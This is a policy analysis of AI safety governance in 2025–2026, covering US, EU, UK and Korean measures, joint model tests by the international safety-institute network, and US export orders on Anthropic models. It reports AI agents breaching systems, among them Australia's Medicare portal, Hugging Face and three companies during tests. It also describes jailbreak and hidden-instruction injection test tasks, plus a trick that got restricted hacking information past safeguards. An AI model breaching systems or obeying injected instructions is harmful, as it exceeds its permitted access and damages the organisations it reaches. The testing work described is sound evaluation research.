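In October the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). By November the task force was offering incentives. At a private meeting on November 12, officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for at least a year so that the companies would report incidents more freely. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) calls this a turnaround and says the relief was meant for AI developers. A summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, carried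 in Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), presents it as relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. The accounts may differ because the meeting was private.

On December 3 the six companies accepted deadlines for the commitments they made in September. By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 each is to have minimum internal standards and "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

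### Binding laws in three states

The state laws cover less than the accord, but prosecutors can enforce them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law, SB 315, is the first to require annual outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Enforcement |
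|---|---|---|
| Federal order, June 2026 | Offer early access to models with strong hacking ability | None; voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None; nonbinding |
| Task force demand, October 2026 | Disclose incidents immediately | No penalty named |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State attorney general; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
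| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; undergo annual audits from 2028 | State authorities |

All three states define a critical incident narrowly. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) find that none of the year's breakouts clearly met the definition. They also find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout, and that the main federal hacking law is hard to apply because prosecutors would have to prove that someone intended the intrusion.

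A foreign government that wants to copy a binding American AI safety law has to copy a state's. Federal officials have been trying to limit these state laws. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill released around the start of June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). One of Washington's motives, both at home and abroad, is to spare American companies the cost of complying with many different laws.

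### The case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest account of the administration's reasons in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competitors and leaves developing countries behind. He also feared that governments would use safety as an excuse for "tyrannical control". He cited nuclear power as a warning of how fear can harm a promising technology. He said governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people.

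American officials also object that rivals can influence international bodies. The AI Action Plan criticized "vague 'codes of conduct'" and Chinese companies' efforts to shape standards for facial recognition. But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, said on June 1 that the administration was discussing joint work with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

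UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that a few countries and a few billionaires should not decide AI's future. Critics who share this view argue that local rules cannot protect people from a model built and tested somewhere else. For example, in 2026 one of OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized.

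Kratsios's worry about established companies is partly justified, because a large developer can afford lawyers that a small one cannot. The American state laws largely address this by putting their heaviest duties on the biggest developers. The nuclear comparison also partly weakens his argument, because international inspections let many countries buy reactors that suppliers would otherwise have been afraid to sell.

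Helberg's argument for local rules is harder to reconcile with American conduct toward Europe. In April 2026, two months after the speech, he told an audience in Brussels that EU regulation was driving American companies away and that Europe was falling behind in ways that would take years to reverse.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026.

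Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts finished the code on July 10, 2025. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and test each model for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, though companies that do not sign must still obey the act.

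American pressure began before the code was finished. Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit on February 11, 2025, that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code, Bloomberg reported. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules.

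The EU weakened or delayed some of its plans. On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. The speech is very unlikely to have caused this, since officials must have drafted the announcement earlier, but they already knew what the new American government thought of such laws. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to its technology laws. The package would postpone most rules for high-risk AI to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026.

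European companies had asked for much of this. In September 2024, before Trump's election, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology firms. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the act. The technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were also late.

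The American mission attacked the code for general-purpose models in April 2025, but the Commission still approved it on August 1. The omnibus mainly postponed the high-risk rules, which many European companies would have had to follow. This suggests that European fears about competitiveness mattered more than American pressure. The pressure may still have contributed. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had discussed changes to the act with the Trump administration.

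The EU postponed its bank capital rules on trading, where its banks compete directly with American ones. But it has few frontier AI developers besides Mistral, so the strictest AI duties fall mostly on American companies, and keeping them costs European industry relatively little. Oatley and Nabors would expect a government to keep such a rule and Washington to call it unfair.

The Commission has also begun to use its powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In October, its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had entered other organizations' systems, including an OpenAI agent that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The companies had already volunteered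 some documents, but the office judged them insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the requests the first test of the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the office "has started enforcing these rules" (Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*).

Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these cases, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, so the office could still lose the argument. The act defines a serious incident by results such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Fischer and Presta add that people often question how effective the EU's reporting rules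 are. Even so, the AI Office demanded answers from two leading American developers while Washington was objecting to European regulation.

### Britain's postponed bill

Britain never wrote its planned rule for the most powerful AI models. Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the few companies that develop them. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers said they would seek suitable legislation. They intended to make developers' voluntary promises to let AISI test their models legally binding.

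The British government had hoped to publish its AI bill before Christmas 2024 but did not. On February 11, 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. Later that month, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill again, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June 2025, they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and they did not expect to introduce it before 2026.

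Washington has made no public demand that mentions Britain's AI bill, but it has put pressure on Britain over other matters. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement the two countries had signed three months earlier, reportedly over complaints about Britain's digital services tax and food standards. If the United States suppressed the AI bill, it did so by example or because British ministers anticipated its objections.

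The dates are consistent with American influence but don't prove it. Britain first delayed its AI bill after Trump's election but before his inauguration, when ministers could guess his views but had received no request from his government. They also had a strong domestic motive. In January 2025 they adopted a plan to use AI to speed up economic growth, and a dispute over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work was making any AI bill harder to pass. The Bank of England said it was delaying its bank capital rules to see what the United States would do. Ministers gave no such reason for delaying the AI bill, so the evidence of American influence is weaker.

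Britain kept AISI, which had begun testing models by agreement with developers before the election. But without the bill, a company can go back on its agreement and refuse a test without breaking the law.

### South Korea's law and its grace period

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, and the law took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026. Companies have to label AI-generated material and tell users when they are dealing with AI. Suppliers of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in medicine or lending, must manage the risks and keep a person in charge. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations have to assess risks and monitor for accidents, though officials expected few models, if any, to qualify at first. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

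South Korea's science ministry can fine violators up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but in late 2025 it said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The delay could be read as a concession to Washington, because South Korea was then finishing a trade deal with the United States. In the November 2025 fact sheet, it promised that American companies would not face "unnecessary barriers" in its laws on digital services.

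The fact sheet mentions fees for using telecommunications networks and rules for online platforms, but not the AI Basic Act. During the 2025 trade talks, ruling-party lawmakers held back a bill on dominant online platforms because Washington objected to it, which is fairly good evidence of suppression. The AI law was not held back in this way. In late January 2026, days after it took effect, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods, but he said this was because the National Assembly had not approved the trade deal.

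South Korea's grace period on fines looks mostly like domestic policy, although American technology companies had criticized the AI law and also benefit from the delay. Korean startups were asking for more time, and nearly all of those surveyed in late 2025 had no plan for complying. A member of the ruling party had proposed delaying the law's main duties by three years in spring 2025, and President Lee Jae-myung wanted to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers. A $20,000 fine would hardly trouble Google or OpenAI, but the paperwork alone could burden a small Korean company. South Korea kept the law itself, and the ministry can start fining companies without going back to the legislature.

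American pressure worked best where Washington named a particular rule and tied it to trade, as it did with the Korean platform bill. None of the three AI laws fits that pattern well. The EU's code came closest, since American diplomats opposed it by name, but American companies needed the EU market.

### Safety rules that companies carry abroad

American developers might spread safety standards even if their government does not. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a company usually trains one and sells it in many countries with much the same safeguards. If California or the EU makes the company test the model, users in Jakarta benefit too. American companies follow European rules to reach European customers, much as European companies in Simmons's accounting example followed American rules to reach American investors.

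Allies also helped start the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which spread to American companies and then into an American law. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish the risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. California later made such frameworks compulsory for its largest developers.

Companies can revise their own frameworks, however. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies can also offer different products in different places. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation.

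Duties to report incidents spread least readily between countries. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, and the office could demand more. Australia learned of its own breach a month late. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and disclosed it only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

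The White House accord could lead to more uniform standards, because the six companies agreed to meet regularly and write them. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, expects Clayton to let them form a self-regulatory organization, as American securities brokers have done. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen argues that nobody will trust the companies to judge their own safety, and that the organization should quickly give allied bodies such as Britain's AISI a forum to take part and give feedback. Allied testers could then comment on standards before American companies applied them worldwide, but they would still need laws from their own governments to insist on changes.

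## The network of AI safety institutes

Allied testers already have a forum in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which met in San Francisco in November 2024. Officials attended from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement that led to the network, but the US list of initial members included Kenya instead, according to the think tank CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

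DataGuidance reported that the members wanted to develop common ways of testing advanced models and to "facilitate shared approaches such as interpreting tests". They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but a government could accept all these criteria without deciding which risks to assess.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network followed the British and American institutes in dropping "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also took over as coordinator.

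CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, stated US aims more openly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's new name suited the United States, but Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months before the United States did. Australia, Canada and Singapore still call theirs safety institutes.

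### Ten members with unequal powers

CSIS found in late 2024 that most members had budgets of around $10 million a year and that the established institutes employed 20 to 30 people each. Many of the figures below are from that time, so some are probably too low now.

| Member | Host | Staff or budget | Main work | Power over developers | Known agreements for pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
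| **Australia** | Industry department | Still being set up in May 2026 | Advice and joint research | None | None known |
| **Britain** | Science and technology department | About £50 million a year | Testing frontier models, research on risks | None | Leading developers, all voluntary |
| **Canada** | Industry department | C$50 million over several years | Research and evaluation | None | None known |
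| **European Union** | European Commission | About 50 staff planned for the AI Office's safety unit | Enforcing the AI Act | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines | Relies on the law |
| **France** | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Draws on existing bodies | Evaluation and security | None | None known |
| **Japan** | Technology agency under the economy ministry | About 30 staff in 2025 | Guidance and testing methods | None | None known |
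| **Kenya** | Government office | No separate institute in late 2024 | Local languages and risks in joint tests | None | None known |
| **Singapore** | Nanyang Technological University | Around $10 million a year | Testing methods and tools | None | None known |
| **South Korea** | State electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned | Research and evaluation | None; the science ministry can impose fines | None known |
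| **United States** | Commerce Department | Around $10 million a year | Security testing, voluntary standards | None | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026); OpenAI and Anthropic earlier |

Some members have looser arrangements with developers. Japan's institute, for example, signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025.

Only the European Union's AI Office can make a developer cooperate. If a developer's answers are inadequate, or if the office suspects a risk to the EU as a whole, it can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, withdraw the model, or recall it.

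Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no such powers and relies on developers' goodwill. Disputes over access exposed this weakness in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

AISI has the advantage of often seeing a model early. The AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office may be unable to use its full powers until Europeans are already using the model. AISI may find a danger weeks sooner but be able only to warn the developer and British ministers. A government that wanted both early access and the power to act on what it found would need a law like the one Britain postponed.

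CAISI also depends on developers' consent, but they have more reason to stay on good terms with Washington. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Officials from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These arrangements may give Washington a better view of the dangers, but they also make the results harder to share with Kenya or even Canada.

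### First joint test: three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They didn't need Meta's permission because anyone could download the model. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. One consisted of school mathematics problems, and another tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would make one up.

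| Tester | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| **Britain** | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| **United States** | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics arose because the testers' programs differed in how they picked out the final answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. After the three teams shared their code and removed these differences, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

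The teams deliberately used different methods on the reading test. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the others gave it basic instructions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the American score was almost ten points higher than the British one as a result. The difference hardly matters on a reading test, but if the question is whether a model can help make a weapon, a tester who puts in little effort will report that the model is safer than it is.

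The Americans also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Second joint test: ten languages

In its next exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore and Japan led this part. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.

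Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then regraded them. Australia repeated the test in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese, to see whether running the models on different systems changed the results.

The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and jailbreaking was the worst category. But English did unexpectedly badly on privacy, where one model scored as much as 14 points lower in English than in the best other language.

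In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the automated grader disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It was most often wrong when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. For instance, when asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man, a model mentioned legal and ethical issues but also explained what the test would need. The automated grader accepted this answer, but the human did not.

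Some disagreements came from differences between countries, not from the model. Canadian officials graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. They also found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Two governments with different laws can therefore judge the same answer differently.

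Britain led a separate test of hacking ability. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a benchmark France had developed. South Korea and Japan supplied translations, and the United States was among the members that helped analyze the results. The participants agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which avoided much of the checking the first exercise had needed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned against taking any of the results as a sign that a system was "unsafe or appropriate for release".

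### Third joint test: agents

By July 2025 the network had moved on to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part in this work. The United States did not, although it attended the network's meeting in Vancouver that month, according to the Australian Government (2025).

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that they could do no real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, an innocent user asked the agent to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. Kenya, which had no institute when the network began, wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Its tasks mentioned the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa, which the Hindi translators replaced with an Indian equivalent.

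The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%, well below the scores in the earlier conversation test. Seah, Zheng and colleagues caution in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that the two exercises used different models and topics. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or did it badly, so a low score could mean it was incompetent rather than unsafe.

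An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers attributed this to the agents having trouble following instructions in Farsi. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Grading was harder than before. The two automated graders disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The humans also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

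Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two more open models. They used Cybench again, along with 79 easier puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode, and gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle. Then they changed one setting at a time. Neither doubling the amount of text a model could use nor rewording its instructions helped much. Making the answers more random lowered one model's scores and left the other's about the same.

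The choice of benchmark mattered far more. In one comparison, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. A ministry that saw only the Intercode figure might be much more alarmed than one that saw only the Cybench figure.

Faults in the tests also made the models look weaker. The testers found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One puzzle named the wrong file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

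### What the 2026 guidance settles

The network began to turn these lessons into common advice in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement, such as setting a clear objective before testing and publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work. In July, members meeting in Seoul completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a longer document for organizations that test other people's models.

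Much of its advice is practical. Testers should check automated graders against human ones, keep full records, report how uncertain their results are, and look for models that cheat or seem to detect that they are being tested. They should also hold back some questions. With a benchmark of 100 questions, a tester might use about 75 to find the instructions that bring out the model's best performance and save the other 25 for the final score. Otherwise, the tester may tune the instructions so closely to the questions that the score comes out too high.

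The guidance covers only existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model makes a person better at a harmful task, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. Many of the most worrying results in AI testing come from this work. The network plans to turn to agents next.

Members also left several questions open, including which tests an institute with little money should run first and whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the answers three institutes have since offered. France's institute advises testers to start from the decision their results will inform. Canada's wants as much openness as possible, but would withhold details that could help someone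 build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Singapore's argues for testing whole products in realistic conditions as well as the models inside them.

The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, although the members named shared interpretation as one of their aims in 2024. Test methods are the easiest place for a first document to start, but the members have not yet jointly stated what would count as a bad result.

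### How software spreads a method

Members have probably influenced one another more through software than through guidance. AISI publicly released its testing program, Inspect, in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a way to score the answers. Inspect runs the test and records every step in a standard format. An institute in another country can download the same test, run it on a different model and compare the records line by line.

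No government has to require this. A new institute saves money by using an existing program instead of writing its own, and it takes on many of the designers' choices along with the code. Simmons found the same willing copying among companies that wanted American investors. Singapore's program, Moonshot, spreads methods in the same way, and the Korea AI Safety Institute lists both programs as the network's evaluation tools.

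In the third joint test, European and Australian officials used a British program to run a version of Cybench that CAISI had written, so the United States influenced a test in which it did not take part. It also has influence through its written advice. The July guidance refers to a CAISI document on automated testing about ten times, though it also cites British, Singaporean and European work.

The members' testing methods are converging. Their first joint test produced avoidable differences, which they largely prevented in the second by agreeing on the software and prompts in advance. The danger is that they will also share mistakes. If ten institutes download a test puzzle that names the wrong file, all ten will underestimate the model's abilities, and their matching results will wrongly seem to confirm the estimate.

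### Which risks to test

The members agree less about what to look for. Britain and the United States once came close to agreeing, when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before or around the models' release in late 2024. They examined Claude's biological, hacking and software abilities and its safeguards. But they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), so they did not share a single test.

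Both governments then narrowed their institutes' work. When Britain renamed AISI, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI continued to work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and added threats from foreign AI. In September 2025, it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. The EU's code of practice is broader because it also covers loss of control and manipulation.

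Hacking is the clearest common ground, since two of the three joint tests covered it and the American government's early-access scheme is built around it. None of the joint tests examined whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, although several members consider this one of the gravest dangers. Secrecy is a likely reason, since CSIS warned before the first meeting that the law might stop institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. The network has spent much of its time on fraud, privacy and weak safeguards in languages other than English, which are everyday problems for Kenya or Singapore that an American developer might easily overlook.

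### What should stop a release

The network has published no common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. Its members have not agreed, for example, on whether an agent that passes 46% of its safety tasks is fit to handle a customer's bank account. The institutes tested models that were already public, so they had no release decision to make.

Better testing methods would not settle disagreements over when to release a model. Suppose two institutes both find that a new model breaks into a test network in three of ten attempts. Their governments could still judge the risk differently. One, whose hospitals run old software, might want to delay release for several months. The other might want its security companies to have the model at once so that they can find weaknesses before criminals do.

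Most members of the network could not enforce a common standard. The EU's AI Office could, but it is governed by European law. The office is at least following the evidence closely. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement work and on recent developments in AI, including incidents and the automation of AI research.

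### Washington, London or neither

The smaller institutes take initiative rather than simply following Washington. Singapore led much of the joint testing, and its software is one of the network's two main tools. France and South Korea ran their own variations in the third exercise. The French testers rewrote the automated grader's instructions because the original version required it to work out something the testers already knew.

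Britain has become the more active partner. On May 25, 2026, it signed a memorandum with Australia under which their institutes will share information about new capabilities and risks and do research together. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the memorandum also makes staff exchanges possible. In October Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership, and they plan to explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

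Neither announcement commits one government to accept the other's assessment of a model. But Australia's institute was still being set up when its government signed, and the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says cooperation is expected both to supply international expertise and to build technical skill at home. Those aims can conflict, because if British findings arrive quickly and cost nothing, they may crowd out Australian testing by giving a minister little reason to pay for a second team.

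Australia would then depend on AISI much as European regulators depended on the FAA for the 737 MAX. If an American developer stopped giving AISI its models, Australia would also lose AISI's warnings about them.

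## Allied access to American models for testing, June to December 2026

Britain's access to American models was disrupted twice in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, one of which AISI had tested before its launch. Washington withdrew the order after 18 days. In September, according to Politico, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Washington reportedly dropped the request 17 days after it became public.

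### The order of June 12

In April 2026, Anthropic first released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of companies and agencies that would use it to repair their own systems. AISI tested this preview and found that it completed a simulated 32-step network attack, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It runs on the same model as Mythos 5 but has safeguards against hacking, some of which Anthropic removes for vetted Mythos users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release. They found no "universal jailbreak", a single trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks.

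Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior American officials that the company's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) bases this account on several media reports. It could not establish whether Amazon had run the test on its own initiative, although an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion.

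The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

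Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in defending its product, but even AISI, which had helped test the safeguards, had no better way to check the government's case.

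### Why lawyers called it new

The order was an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the department's two stated legal grounds. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

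The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. Under the letter, using a model over the internet also counted as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

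The order's reach was just as unusual. Nobody had previously used a regulation about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order within weeks, so companies still do not know whether it could lawfully issue another.

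### What the allies asked for

The British government, then led by Keir Starmer, spent the following weekend trying to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An anonymous source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Citing The Telegraph, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that American officials expected to lift the restriction for every country if they lifted it at all. Neither government is known to have published the request or the answer.

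That Sunday, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that allies would be at fault if they "don't build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, that week. Three unnamed diplomats described talks there about letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Delegates raised the idea mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The idea resembles the exemptions Washington gave in 2022 to countries that copied its controls on exports to Russia, but the diplomats mentioned no rule a trusted partner would have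 to adopt.

The summit produced no such scheme, and the partners Washington chose ten days later were all American. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to certain organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The letter also exempted foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic.

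OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners on the same day, at the administration's request, AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

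Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on procedures for future models. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide from July 1. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreigners because Anthropic was still working out with the government which international partners could have it.

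The European Union fared even worse than Britain. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### The September request

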